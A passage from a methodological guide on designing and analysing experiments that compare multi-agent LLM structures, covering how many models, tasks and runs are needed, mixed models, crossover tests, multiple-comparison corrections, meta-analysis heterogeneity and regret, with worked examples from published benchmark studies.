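5. Read a few complete transcripts from each structure, including some failures.

The check needs a rule, written in advance, for when to leave a model out. Without one, the experimenter may be tempted to blame the harness only for models that don't fit a pattern. If the experimenter fixes a fault that affects a model after scoring has begun, they need to rerun every structure with that model, including those that seemed to work.

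## How many models, tasks and repeats the test needs

A comparison of agent structures can support a claim about the models tested or about models in general, including those not yet released. The same scores may be strong evidence for the first claim and almost none for the second, so the experimenter has to choose a claim before deciding how many models, tasks and repeated runs to use.

### Fixed and random factors

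Statisticians call a factor fixed when the conclusion covers only the levels in the experiment, and random when those levels stand in for others. Structures are nearly always fixed, because an engineer who compares a chain with a gated chain wants to know about those two. Tasks are nearly always random, because agents will be deployed on tasks other than the 23 in PinchBench. Models are fixed for an engineer who will deploy one of the four tested, but random for a researcher who writes that "gates help language models".

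In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark described a mistake he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Researchers tested many people on a few words, then drew conclusions about the whole language, although their statistics allowed only for differences between people, not between words. If a word list happens to include some unusually memorable nouns, testing another thousand people on the same list won't reveal the problem. Simulations by Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, showed that in extreme cases the mistake raises the rate of false positives at least tenfold, for example from 5% to 50%.

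Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, found the same bias in studies that use a few pictures of faces to represent a whole group of people. They recommend a mixed model, a regression that treats both the participants and the pictures as samples. Yarkoni, in *The generalizability crisis*, applies the same criticism to tasks and research sites, and argues that researchers' verbal claims are often much broader than their statistics support. A study that runs three models on hundreds of tasks has the same weakness, because its models, like Clark's words, are only a sample of a larger group.

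### Are the models a sample of anything?

Experimenters pick language models that are cheap, popular or easy to access, rather than drawing them at random. Developers train on overlapping data and copy one another's methods, and the models that readers care about most may not exist yet. So one could object that there is no population to generalise to, and that an interval for "models in general" is meaningless.

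Researchers who measure language models disagree about whether to treat the models they test as a sample from a broader population or as a fixed set. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) treats seven providers' models as a sample. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats the model as a fixed choice and recommends reporting how much the result changes with it. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) bases the choice on the claim being made. In Kishore's simulated example, three models grade language learners' writing. Treating the three as fixed raises the reliability of the grades from 0.93 to 0.98 without any new data, because disagreement between the models no longer counts as error. The higher figure applies only to those three models.

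The objection is right about the sampling, but it doesn't make general claims any safer. An interval that treats the models as a random sample leaves out any bias in how the experimenter chose them, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Anyone who rejects the interval can still draw conclusions about the tested models, but not about others.

A narrower population makes the assumption more believable. An experimenter might define the population as the models on sale this month that solve at least half the tasks alone. If there are eight of these and the experiment includes six, only two are untested, and the variance from the choice of models falls by three quarters.

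Models from the same family also provide less information than unrelated ones. If each family has *m* models whose contrasts have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of models is the total divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. Twelve models from four families of three, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family, therefore provide about as much information as six unrelated models.

### The variance of a contrast

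Suppose an experimenter runs two structures with M models on T tasks, R times each, and averages the difference in their scores. If the models and tasks are both samples, the variance of that average is

Var(contrast) = σ²(model) / M + σ²(task) / T + σ²(model × task) / MT + σ²(run) / MTR

The first three variances come from the structure × model, structure × task and structure × model × task interactions. The last is the chance variation in the difference between the two structures when both are rerun on the same task with the same model. More repeats shrink only the last variance, because R appears in no other term.

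The table assumes that the contrast has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between models, 20 between tasks, 20 for the three-way interaction, and 58 for run noise. The run-noise figure is for pass-or-fail tasks whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. An attempt is one try at one task.

| Models | Tasks | Runs per cell | Attempts per structure | Standard error of the contrast |
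|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100 | 1 | 1,200 | 3.9 points |
| 12 | 100 | 2 | 2,400 | 3.8 points |
| 12 | 200 | 1 | 2,400 | 3.4 points |
| 24 | 100 | 1 | 2,400 | 3.1 points |
| 3 | 100 | 4 | 1,200 | 6.4 points |

Doubling the repeats hardly changes the standard error, even though run noise is by far the largest of the four variances, because averaging over 1,200 attempts already removes most of that noise. Doubling the number of models requires the same number of attempts and reduces the standard error about four times as much. The design in the last row uses as many attempts as the one in the first, but its error is much larger because it uses them for repeats with three models.

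The standard error depends as much on which models and tasks the claim covers as on the design. In the first row, it is 3.9 points for a claim about other models and other tasks, 2.7 points for the same 12 models on other tasks, and 1.7 points for the same models on the same tasks.

Similarly, in Kishore's simulation, asking one model the same question five times raised the reliability of the grades only from 0.74 to 0.78, while four calls spread over two models and two wordings of the prompt raised it to 0.88. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) likewise argues that when a benchmark uses AI judges that favour particular systems, only adding more judges helps, not adding more questions. It adds that some repeats are still needed to measure the noise.

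The formula assumes that chance affects each attempt separately. But a crash or an outage can ruin a whole run, and adding tasks doesn't average that out. An experimenter who can't repeat runs on another day should at least split each cell's tasks between two days.

### Three models and a 22-point average

The seven-institution study compares Edo, the team of parallel units, with a single agent on three models. On PinchBench, Edo scored 52.6 points higher than the single agent with MiniMax, 9.4 points lower with Kimi and 23.9 points higher with Gemini. The average lead of 22.4 points would be a strong reason to use Edo if it held for other models.

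The three leads have a standard deviation of 31.0 points, which divided by the square root of three gives a standard error of 17.9. With only three values, a 95% interval for the average lead extends 4.3 standard errors either way, from about −55 to +99 points. A lead can only range from −100 to +100 points, so the three results barely narrow down the average over other models.

Repeating the runs would not have helped much. If chance affects each task separately, run noise can explain at most about 23% of the variance between the three leads. Removing all this noise would narrow the interval only to about −45 to +90. Excluding Kimi, whose scores may come from a software fault, leaves only two models, so the interval becomes wider than the possible range of scores.

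If the spread between models is 31 points, a test needs about 20 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true average lead of 20 points at the 5% significance level. This chance is the test's power. With three models the power is about 10%, and adding tasks can't raise it. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, describe this limit in psychology, where experimenters often add participants but keep the same few stimuli. Power then levels off, sometimes far below 100%.

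The figure of 20 models is very rough because it relies on a standard deviation estimated from only three values. The 95% interval for that standard deviation starts at 16 points, which would require about eight models, and its upper end is too high to be useful. Kishore found the same problem in the simulation, where the interval for the variance in the three models' average severity ran from 0.02 to 4.1.

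On ClaweBench, the same comparison gives −2.4, +0.5 and −3.3 points. The average is −1.7, with an interval of −6.7 to +3.2. If the true spread between models were as small as the spread of these three values, four models would be enough to detect a 5-point lead. Their standard deviation is 2.0 points, hardly larger than the 1.7 that chance alone might produce between two single runs. The number of models a study needs therefore depends on the benchmark and on which two structures the experimenter compares.

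### Why interactions usually take more data

Testing whether a contrast changes is harder than testing whether it exists. The statistician Andrew Gelman gives a rule of thumb in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). Applied to two structures and two kinds of task, the argument has four steps:

1. With N attempts in total, each structure gets half of them. If single attempts have a standard deviation of σ, the average lead has a standard error of 2σ/√N.
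2. The interaction is the lead on one kind of task minus the lead on the other. It uses four averages of N/4 attempts each, so its standard error is 4σ/√N, twice as large.
3. Gelman supposes that an interaction is typically half the size of the average effect. Relative to its standard error, it is then four times smaller.
4. Precision improves with the square root of the sample, so matching the power takes 4² = 16 times as many attempts.

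An experiment with 80% power for the average lead then has only 10% power for the interaction. The few interaction estimates that reach significance are, on average, more than three times the true size. This is a good reason to distrust an interaction noticed in a study designed to compare averages.

The third step is an empirical assumption, and Gelman's follow-up, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), shows how much the result depends on it. The first three rows below use that post's effect sizes, and the last is an invented crossover.

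| Lead on hard tasks | Lead on easy tasks | Average lead | Interaction | Sample for the interaction, compared with the average lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +25 | +15 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| +30 | +10 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| +40 | 0 | 20 | 40 | The same |
| +25 | −15 | 5 | 40 | One sixteenth |

In a crossover, the interaction is always more than twice the average lead, so the factor of 16 never applies. But a significant interaction doesn't prove a crossover, as the third row shows. To prove one, the experimenter has to show that one structure wins on hard tasks and the other on easy ones, using half the data for each. In the last row, the 15-point lead on easy tasks is the harder one to establish, taking about 3.6 times as many attempts as a 20-point average lead would.

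An experimenter may also want to show that a lead found on one benchmark shrinks on another. The blog Data Colada works out an equivalent case, in which the first study used 100 observations and the new condition removes 70% of the effect. The second study then needs 800 observations.

For claims about kinds of model, the sample size is the number of models. Testing whether Edo's lead over a single agent is 10 points larger with strong models than with weak ones would take about 300 models, given a spread of 31 points. At that spread, only very large differences between kinds of model are practical to test.

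### Paired tasks and clustered errors

Some extra precision costs nothing. If both structures attempt the same tasks, the experimenter can subtract their scores task by task and calculate the standard error from the differences. This removes the variation that comes from some tasks being harder for everyone. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × SE(A) × SE(B) × r)

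where r is the correlation between the two structures' scores across tasks. If each structure has a standard error of 4 points, an unpaired comparison has one of 5.7. With a correlation of 0.5, pairing lowers it to 4.

Pairing also makes repeats more useful, because it removes variation between tasks but leaves the run noise that repeats reduce. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both for many pairs of models and found that run noise was usually larger. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, two models typically had to differ by 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem. Pairing reduced that to 8 points, and pairing with many answers per problem reduced it to between 2 and 4. This is consistent with the advice to add models before repeats, because Wang's results concern only the particular models compared, so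 variation across other models doesn't limit their precision.

Miller offers a way to plan such a comparison. In one of Miller's examples, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions when run noise is negligible. That calculation uses a variance of 1/9, but the stated assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the number to about 730. With the corrected variance, and with run noise included, going from one answer per question to ten on 198 questions would lower the smallest detectable difference from about 12.9 to 6.8 points (Miller's figures are 13.2 and 7.5).

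Miller also warns against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, just to reduce noise. At a lower temperature, the model tends to give the same answer every time. Results vary less between runs, but the model tends to always solve or always fail tasks it used to solve half the time. In one of Miller's examples, this triples the variance that repeats can't remove.

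Tasks that come in groups need a further correction. The reading benchmark DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong, so the questions are not independent. Clustered standard errors allow for this by treating each passage as one draw. On DROP, Miller found that clustered standard errors were three times as large as ordinary ones, so the benchmark was about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. On MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in several languages, they were 1.9 times as large. Claw-Eval's tasks that appear in two languages need the same correction, and so do repeated attempts at one task.

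These corrections are still uncommon. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's estimate that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons, so a lack of software is no longer much of an obstacle.

### Full, fractional and two-stage designs

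A full factorial design runs every structure with every model on every benchmark. The seven-institution study used one with 48 cells. This design lets the experimenter estimate all the interactions, and each run provides evidence about the structure, the model and the task at once. *Do factorial designs really provide equal power for interactions as main effects?* argues that a sample more than adequate for the averages may still be too small for the interactions, because interactions are usually much smaller. This can happen even when the design estimates both equally precisely, as textbooks often say it does. The number of cells also grows quickly. Eight structures, 12 models and four benchmarks make 384 cells.

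A fractional design leaves out some of the cells, and the choice of cells matters a great deal. With two structures, two kinds of task and two models, the standard half-size version has four cells:

- the gated chain on coding with model 1
- the gated chain on reading with model 2
- the chain on coding with model 2
- the chain on reading with model 1

Each structure, task and model appears twice, but neither model runs both structures on the same task. With model 1, the gated chain does only coding and the chain does only reading, and with model 2 the tasks are swapped. If coding is easier than reading, the gated chain will seem to suit model 1 and the chain will seem to suit model 2. This design therefore can't show whether the best structure depends on the model, because that effect can't be separated from the difference in difficulty between the tasks.

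It is much safer to leave out whole pairs of model and benchmark and run all the structures in every remaining pair. Every contrast still compares structures on the same tasks with the same model. Judd and colleagues' 2017 review describes a version of this that splits the sample into blocks. Suppose an experimenter has 12 models and can run 50 tasks with each. Using the same 50 tasks for every model gives T = 50. Splitting the models into three blocks of four, and giving each block its own 50 tasks, gives T = 150 for the same number of attempts. But models in different blocks share no tasks, so their scores are harder to compare.

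A two-stage design first tries many structures on a few models, then tests the two most promising on new models and new tasks. It needs new tasks because the winner of the first stage probably owes some of its lead to luck. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* similarly argues that a replication in psychology should draw new stimuli, since quirks of the original ones may have produced the result, and that it often needs more of them. The experimenter can also use the first stage to find faults in the harness, estimate the variances and write down predictions. The disadvantage of the design is that a structure that does badly with the first few models never gets tested with the others.

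### An affordable design

The design below tests in two stages whether the better of two team structures depends on the kind of task. It compares two kinds, such as work that splits into parallel parts and work that doesn't, and uses two benchmarks for each.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Seven structures, including a single agent, and one placebo variant | The two chosen structures, a placebo variant of one of them, and a single agent |
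| Models | 3 | 12 others |
| Benchmarks | 4 | The same 4 |
| Tasks per benchmark | 20 | 50 others |
| Runs per cell | 2 | 1, split between two days |
| Total runs | 192 | 192 |
| Total attempts | 3,840 | 9,600 |

The two stages take 384 runs and 13,440 attempts. Running all eight versions with 12 models on 50 tasks per benchmark would take 19,200 attempts, even without repeats. In *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, the 24 combinations on PinchBench used an average of 124,000 tokens per task. At that rate, the two stages would use about 1.7 billion tokens, which would cost about $1,700 at an assumed price of $1 per million. Expensive models could make the cost several times higher.

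With the standard deviations assumed earlier (10 points between models, 20 between tasks, 20 for the three-way interaction and 58 for run noise), stage 2 would have 80% power to detect the following differences.

| Claim | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|
| One structure leads on one kind of task, for other models and tasks | 12 points |
| The same, but only for these 12 models | 7 to 8 points |
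| One structure leads on one kind of task with one particular model | 18 points |
| The lead differs between the six strongest and the six weakest models | 20 points |

The experiment would almost certainly detect a crossover with 12-point leads in opposite directions, because that is a 24-point interaction. Establishing both leads separately is harder, and the leads would have to be about 13 points for an 80% chance of success.

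The spread between models is the weakest assumption. If it were 5 points, the design could detect a 9-point lead for models in general. If it were 31 points, as in the comparison between Edo and the single agent, the lead would have to be about 29 points to be detected. If the 12 models are so closely related that they give only as much information as six unrelated ones, the smallest detectable lead rises from 12 points to about 15. The four benchmarks are fixed in all these calculations, so the results would apply to similar tasks from the same benchmarks. Two benchmarks of each kind are too few to estimate how much results would differ on other benchmarks.

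The average scores of the placebo variant and its original over 12 models and 100 tasks should be within 3.3 points of each other 95% of the time, compared with the gap of about 17 points in Chen and colleagues' single run of ten problems. A gap above 3.3 points would suggest that something, such as an outage, is affecting many tasks at once, and that the other differences are less certain than they look.

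The number of models needed quickly becomes impractical as the lead gets smaller. With a spread of 10 points between models, detecting a 5-point lead for models in general would take more than 30 models, even with unlimited tasks. An engineer who has already chosen a model can avoid this by limiting the claim to that model. Running each of two structures four times on each of 400 tasks of one kind takes 3,200 attempts and can detect a lead of just under 6 points. The result would provide very little evidence about other models, so the engineer would have to repeat the test after switching.

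## Analysing the results and deciding how far they reach

Even when one way of organising the agents has a clearly higher average score than the others, that average may be a poor guide to results with the next model. The analysis should therefore examine the individual contrasts before summarising them.

### Plotting every contrast

For each pair of structures, the experimenter should plot one structure's lead over the other for every model on every benchmark, with a 95% interval around each point and a line at zero. The plot should also include the placebo variant's leads, which show how far points fall from zero by chance.

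The comparison by Sourati and colleagues of a team with a single agent shows why this comes first. The team leads by 4.0 points on average across their seven models, but that lead comes entirely from GPT-5.5. On a plot, three models are below zero, three are a little above it, and GPT-5.5 is at +32.5. Without GPT-5.5, the average is −0.8.

### Fitting a mixed model

A mixed model, the kind of regression that treats some factors as samples, divides up the variation in the plot. Suppose the experiment compares two structures on two kinds of task, and every attempt passes or fails. The equation is

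log-odds of passing = average + structure + kind + (structure × kind) + model + (structure × model) + (structure × kind × model) + task + (structure × task) + (model × task)

| Term | Meaning | Treated as |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | The average lead of one structure over the other | Fixed |
| Kind | How much harder one kind of task is | Fixed |
| Structure × kind | How much the lead changes between the two kinds | Fixed |
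| Model | How capable each language model is | Random |
| Structure × model | How much the lead varies between models | Random |
| Structure × kind × model | How much the effect of the kind of task on the lead varies between models | Random |
| Task | How hard each task is within its kind | Random |
| Structure × task | How much the lead varies between tasks of one kind | Random |
| Model × task | How much some models struggle with particular tasks | Random |

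In lme4, a package for the statistics language R, the same equation is `pass ~ structure * kind + (structure * kind | model) + (structure | task) + (1 | model:task)`. For scores on a continuous scale, the equation is in points instead of log-odds.

The structure × kind term tests whether the lead depends on the task, and the standard deviation of the structure × model term measures how much the lead varies between models. If that standard deviation is 10 points and the average lead is 3, the other structure will win with many models.

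A common mistake is to include terms for the model and the task but leave out the terms that let the lead vary across models and tasks. The equation then treats the lead as the same with every model and on every task of one kind, so the interval around it is too narrow. In the earlier design with 12 models and 100 tasks, the standard error would be about 1.7 points instead of 3.9.

With three or four models, software often estimates the structure × model variance as exactly zero, usually because there were too few models to measure it. In that case, it is safer to report the lead for each model separately and make no claim about other models.

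The results also need converting back to percentage points before anyone acts on them. A lead of 0.4 in log-odds equals 10 points where the success rate is 50%, but less than 2 points where it is 95%.

### Testing for a crossover

In 1985 the statisticians Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon published a test for actual reversals, as opposed to leads that only change size. They designed it for clinical trials, where a treatment might help some groups of patients and harm others, but language models or kinds of task can take the place of the patient groups:

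1. Divide each model's lead by its standard error and square the result.
2. Add up the squares for the models where structure A leads, and separately for those where structure B leads.
3. Compare the smaller total with a threshold. At the 5% level it is 4.2 for three models and 8.4 for seven.

The smaller total matters because a crossover needs convincing evidence in both directions. If A leads with every model, the smaller total is zero.

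If the tasks are independent, each lead that Sourati and colleagues measured across 1,514 tasks has a standard error of at most about 1.8 points. When each lead is divided by its standard error and squared, the squares add up to about 340 for the models that did better in a team and 38 for those that did better alone. Both totals are far above the threshold of 8.4, and the smaller would still be above it, at 9.5, if the true standard errors were twice as large. The crossover also remains when GPT-5.5 is removed.

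The PinchBench results from the seven-institution study are much weaker. Assuming the worst-case noise for 23 independent tasks, one run per cell gives each lead a standard error of about 14.7 points. Tang beat the US federal team by 45.2 points with MiniMax and 8.6 with Kimi, but lost by 23.9 with Gemini. The smaller total is (23.9 / 14.7)² = 2.6, below the threshold of 4.2, so chance could have produced the reversal in the published scores. If the leads had stayed the same, a second run of every cell would have been enough to establish the reversal.

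### Correcting for many comparisons

Eight structures make 28 pairs. Comparing each pair on 12 models and four benchmarks takes 1,344 comparisons, and about 67 of them would be significant at the 5% level even if all the structures performed equally well.

Holm's correction accounts for multiple comparisons. The experimenter orders the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the smallest by the number of comparisons, the next by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first result above 0.05.

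On PinchBench, the strongest evidence is for a crossover between the Mongol team and Edo (p = 0.002), followed by one between Tang and the single agent (p = 0.018). Holm's correction for 28 pairs raises these p-values to 0.05 and 0.49. The result for the Mongol team and Edo depends entirely on the Kimi runs, which a software fault may have spoiled. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the differences between cells on PinchBench, but the data can't reliably identify which structures cross over.

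The number of results that stay significant after a correction for multiple comparisons depends on which comparisons are included. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested combinations of five parts of a single agent: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. With the model Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require linking several facts, an agent with only the tools scored 0.233 over ten runs, and one with all five parts scored 0.177. Liu applied Holm's correction to six comparisons with the tools-only agent. Five had p-values below 0.05 before the correction, and four remained significant after it. But the published table has ten such comparisons, and correcting for all ten leaves only two significant. Listing the planned comparisons before the first run would prevent doubt about which ones to include.

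### Reporting uncertain ranks

A ranking from first to eighth looks more precise than the scores justify. On ClaweBench with Kimi, for instance, the Soviet team scored half a point higher than Qin-Han, but given the estimated noise in single runs, there is only about a 60% chance that it is really better.

The bootstrap is a simple way to measure this uncertainty. The experimenter draws a new set of tasks at random from the old ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the ranking. After several thousand draws, they can report how often each structure came first and the range of places it took in 95% of the draws. To make a claim about other models, the experimenter needs to resample the models as well.

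Resampling tasks doesn't show what would happen with different prompts. Liu rewrote the prompts in three versions with the same meaning and ranked six combinations of parts under each. The order changed considerably between versions, with rank correlations of only 0.14 to 0.49, but the tools-only agent beat the agent with all five parts in every version.

### A large interaction with no change of winner

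In April 2026, Zhou and Chan (2026), in *Runtime Burden Allocation for Structured LLM Routing in Agentic Expert Systems*, reported a full factorial experiment on something simpler than a team. A router reads each request and decides whether the chat, task, developer or document part of a larger system should handle it. They varied four factors:

- **Mode:** four ways for the model to return its decision, such as a complete record or a short code that ordinary software expands into one.
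- **Backend:** a model from the OpenAI, Gemini or Llama family.
- **Constraint:** limited or unlimited settings.
- **Transport:** the answer arrives all at once or as a stream.

This makes 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations. Each handled 324 requests, for a total of 15,552. Zhou and Chan then fitted an equation with terms for backend, mode, constraint, transport and the interaction between backend and mode. The table gives routing accuracy.

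| Mode | Gemini | OpenAI | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete record, small output limit | 86.1% | 85.7% | 82.3% |
| Complete record, large output limit | 86.1% | 85.9% | 82.4% |
| Complete record, package named for streaming | 61.0% | 61.1% | 53.9% |
| Short code, expanded by software | 63.0% | 58.5% | 22.8% |

The interaction between backend and mode has an F statistic of 136.52 and a partial eta squared of 0.960. Partial eta squared is the variation due to one term, divided by that variation plus the leftover noise. This experiment had very little noise, and some cells had the same accuracy in all four of their settings. A term can therefore have a partial eta squared close to 1 without being large compared with the others. The published F values imply that mode accounts for 75% of the total variation in accuracy, the interaction for 13% and backend for 11%.

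Zhou and Chan conclude that no mode is best everywhere, but in their accuracy results a complete record with a large limit comes first or ties for first with all three backends. Most of the interaction comes from the short code, which loses 23 points with Gemini, 27 with OpenAI and 60 with Llama. An engineer who cares only about accuracy can ignore the interaction. It matters more to someone who wants to save money, because the short code needs only 35% to 42% as many tokens, and how much accuracy it loses depends heavily on the backend.

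The averages also hide differences between kinds of request. With Gemini, the short code left accuracy on chat requests at 88.9% but cut it on developer requests from 88.9% to 40.7%. An equation fitted to 48 averages has no term for individual requests, so its F statistic can't be used to tell how the interaction would change with a new set of requests. Zhou and Chan therefore limit their statistical conclusions to the combinations they tested.

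### Interactions that fit the data but don't predict

Adding terms to an equation always improves its fit to the data that produced it, even when the terms describe only noise. Liu, for example, ran all 32 combinations of the agent's five parts on 100 HotpotQA questions, then fitted two equations to the scores.

| Equation | Parameters | R-squared | Leave-one-out R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each part has one constant effect | 6 | 0.916 | 0.872 |
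| The same, plus all ten pairs of parts | 16 | 0.937 | 0.748 |

The leave-one-out figure comes from predicting each combination with the equation fitted to the other 31. Adding the pairs improved the fit slightly but made these predictions much worse. The Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, also favours the simpler equation, by 25.3.

This result concerns parts of one agent on one small model, so it doesn't show that interactions between governance structures are also useless for prediction. It also doesn't rule out interactions between the parts, because 32 noisy scores are too few to estimate ten interactions well.

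The simpler equation's high R-squared also overstates how useful it is. Combinations with tools averaged 0.204 and those without averaged 0.043, and this difference accounts for about 86% of the variation in the published scores. Agents without tools scored close to zero partly because the tools part included the instruction for submitting an answer. An engineer would choose only among combinations with tools, where the equation is much less useful.

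Some apparent interactions shrank when Liu repeated the runs. In the first run, adding structured reasoning lowered the score of an agent with only tools by 0.067, but raised the score of an agent with tools, planning and reflection by 0.094. Liu treats such changes of sign as evidence that the value of a part depends on the others. But over ten runs, the tools-only agent lost only 0.018 from the addition, and the score of the agent with all four parts fell from 0.254 to 0.170. Researchers should therefore test whether an interaction improves predictions on data that they didn't use to find it.

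### What to hold out

The choice of data to hold out determines what a prediction test can show. Holding out single cells, as Kim and colleagues did for their 87% figure, is a weak test. Stricter tests hold out something the engineer will encounter for the first time.

| Held out | What a good prediction supports |
|---|---|
| Tasks | The result applies to other tasks from the same benchmark |
| Whole benchmarks | It applies to other benchmarks of a similar kind |
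| Models | It applies to other models from the developers tested |
| Model families | It applies to models from other developers |

To test a claim about models, the experimenter leaves out one model, picks the structure with the best average on the rest, and reports the regret of using that structure with the missing model. After repeating this for every model, the experimenter can compare the average regret with that of picking a structure at random. Claims about benchmarks and model families can be tested the same way. A test of families should leave out every model from one developer at once, because keeping a closely related model would make the prediction too easy.

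The published scores of the seven-institution study, including its single agent, are enough to try this.

| Held out | Choice made from | Regret, in points | Regret of a random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model in turn, on PinchBench | The other two models on PinchBench | 41.8 | 32.5 |
| Each model in turn, on ClaweBench | The other two models on ClaweBench | 0.2 | 4.9 |
| PinchBench | The same model on ClaweBench | 29.9 | 32.5 |
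| ClaweBench | The same model on PinchBench | 5.9 | 4.9 |

Results from two models were an excellent guide to the third on ClaweBench, but worse than no guide on PinchBench. Using results from one benchmark to choose for the other worked about as well as choosing at random, which fits the near-zero rank correlations between the two. The exact figures deserve little weight, because three models allow only three attempts at each prediction and the Kimi scores are doubtful.

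A test can also give a misleadingly good result if it holds out the wrong thing. Liu's leave-one-out test used the same 8B model for every combination. When Liu ran all 32 combinations on the 70B version of Llama 3.1, the tools-only agent fell from first place to fifteenth, scoring 0.369 against 0.441 for the best combination. With one run of 100 questions, some of that gap may be chance, but a reader could not have predicted it from the high leave-one-out figure.

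### A clear average and an unpredictable next case

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's *PACE* (November 2026) includes a meta-analysis, which pools results from separate studies. It tries to separate the benefit of communication between agents from the benefit of generating more answers or thinking for longer, so its pooled estimate excludes comparisons with a single attempt by one agent. The estimate uses 474 contrasts from eight studies. The single agent sampled several answers in 360 of these contrasts and worked under a matched limit in the other 114.

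| What each study held equal | Contrasts | Average lead of teams, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking tokens (Tran and Kiela) | 96 | −0.7 |
| Maximum number of steps (Kim and colleagues) | 18 | −4.2 |
| Number of sampled answers and number of agents | 14 | −3.1 |
| At most 16 answers | 42 | −2.1 |
| Nothing, but it recorded costs | 107 | −4.1 |
| No matched budget, debates on nine benchmarks | 140 | −7.3 |
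| No budgets reported, mainly coordinator systems | 29 | −7.0 |
| No budgets reported, debates on seven benchmarks | 28 | −2.1 |

The pooled estimate excludes two contrasts from a ninth study because their costs were only roughly comparable. In those two, teams led by an average of 2 points. All the contrasts, including the pooled ones, compare a team with a single agent, so they can't show whether one team structure beats another.

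Sajjadi Mohammadabadi pooled the contrasts with a mixed model that groups them by study. The average contrast is −0.195 in log-odds, with a 95% interval from −0.323 to −0.067. At that average, if a single agent answers 50% of questions correctly, a team would answer 45% correctly.

The average stays negative in all 288 variants of the analysis and when any one study is left out, ranging from −0.233 to −0.145 in the latter case. But its interval includes zero if the errors within each study are strongly correlated. It would also include zero if we added two more studies of typical size in which teams did moderately better.

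Real differences between contrasts within the same study account for 93% of the variation in the results, a measure called heterogeneity. The rest comes from sampling error and differences between studies. A confidence interval for the average leaves out most of this spread because it shows only how precisely the average is known. A prediction interval shows the range in which a new result would probably fall.

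| 95% interval for | Log-odds | Team's score if the single agent scores 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The average over all studies | −0.323 to −0.067 | 42% to 48% |
| The average of a new study | −0.515 to +0.125 | 37% to 53% |
| A new contrast | −1.41 to +1.02 | 20% to 73% |

The last interval is so wide because it adds the variance between contrasts within a study, which is 0.230, compared with only about 0.014 between studies. A thousand more contrasts would estimate the average more precisely but leave the last interval almost unchanged. Similarly, measuring more people gives a better estimate of average height without making the next person's height easier to guess.

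The individual results show the same spread. Teams did worse than the single agent in 171 contrasts and better in 35, counting only differences larger than chance would readily explain. If there were no real differences, we would expect about 12 of each. So some of the gains are probably real, even though teams did worse on average.

To predict new cases better, researchers would need to find the features that separate gains from losses. The obvious groupings in *PACE* don't separate them. The average is negative for debates (−3.5 points) and central coordinators (−5.8), for small models (−9.0) and the largest commercial ones (−3.4), and in every subject area.

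Some of the apparent unpredictability comes from unequal tools and probable software faults, which a well-run experiment can avoid. One hand-built team scored 96.5% on a benchmark where sampled answers from a single agent scored 57.0%, but the team had special tools. At the other extreme, one framework running Llama 3.1 8B scored between 5% and 25% on six benchmarks where the same model alone scored between 40% and 86%. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suspects that the framework's software failed with such a small model. The contrasts are also unevenly spread, since only 62 of the 474 involve software engineering or web research.

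An experimenter can calculate both kinds of interval for a new comparison. The prediction interval for a new model is

average lead ± t × √(SE² + σ²(model))

where SE is the standard error of the average lead, σ(model) is the standard deviation of the lead between models, and t is about 2.2 with 12 models. Suppose 12 models give an average lead of 12 points, with a standard error of 3.9 and a spread of 10. The confidence interval runs from about 3 to 21 points, so the structure is clearly better on average. The prediction interval runs from −12 to +36, and the chance that the structure will be worse with the next model is about one in seven.

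### The strongest sentence each design supports

| Design | Strongest sentence it can support |
|---|---|
| One model, one benchmark, one run per structure | "A scored higher than B in this run." |
| One model, one benchmark, many tasks and repeated runs | "With this model, A beats B on tasks from this benchmark." |
| One model, several benchmarks of each of two kinds, with both leads established | "With this model, A is better on these benchmarks of the first kind, and B on these of the second." |
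| Three models, one run per cell | "The structures ranked differently with these three models, and some of the reversals may be chance." |
| Several models, many tasks, and a crossover test that passes after correction | "The better structure differs between these models." |
| A dozen or more models from several families, with accurate predictions for held-out families | "A beats B on average with current models on these benchmarks, and its lead with a new model will probably fall in this range." |
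| The same, with accurate predictions for held-out benchmarks too | "This rule for choosing between A and B works on new benchmarks of these kinds and with models from other developers." |
| The same rule, written down in advance and tested on models released later | "The rule still worked with the next generation of models." |
| A meta-analysis with high heterogeneity | "A did worse than B on average in these studies, but the next comparison could go either way." |

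## Using the result: one structure, a choice per task, or a new test

After comparing structures, an engineer can use one for every task, choose one for each task, or test again when the model changes. Regret is the score lost by keeping one structure, so it measures how much the alternatives could raise the score.

### Regret in the seven-institution study

In *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, keeping one institution for all three models costs about 20 points on PinchBench and almost nothing on ClaweBench.

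| Results | Best fixed institution | Its average score | Average of the best institution for each model | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PinchBench, three models | Edo | 61.2 | 81.1 | 20 |
| PinchBench without Kimi | Edo | 85.7 | 88.0 | 2.3 |
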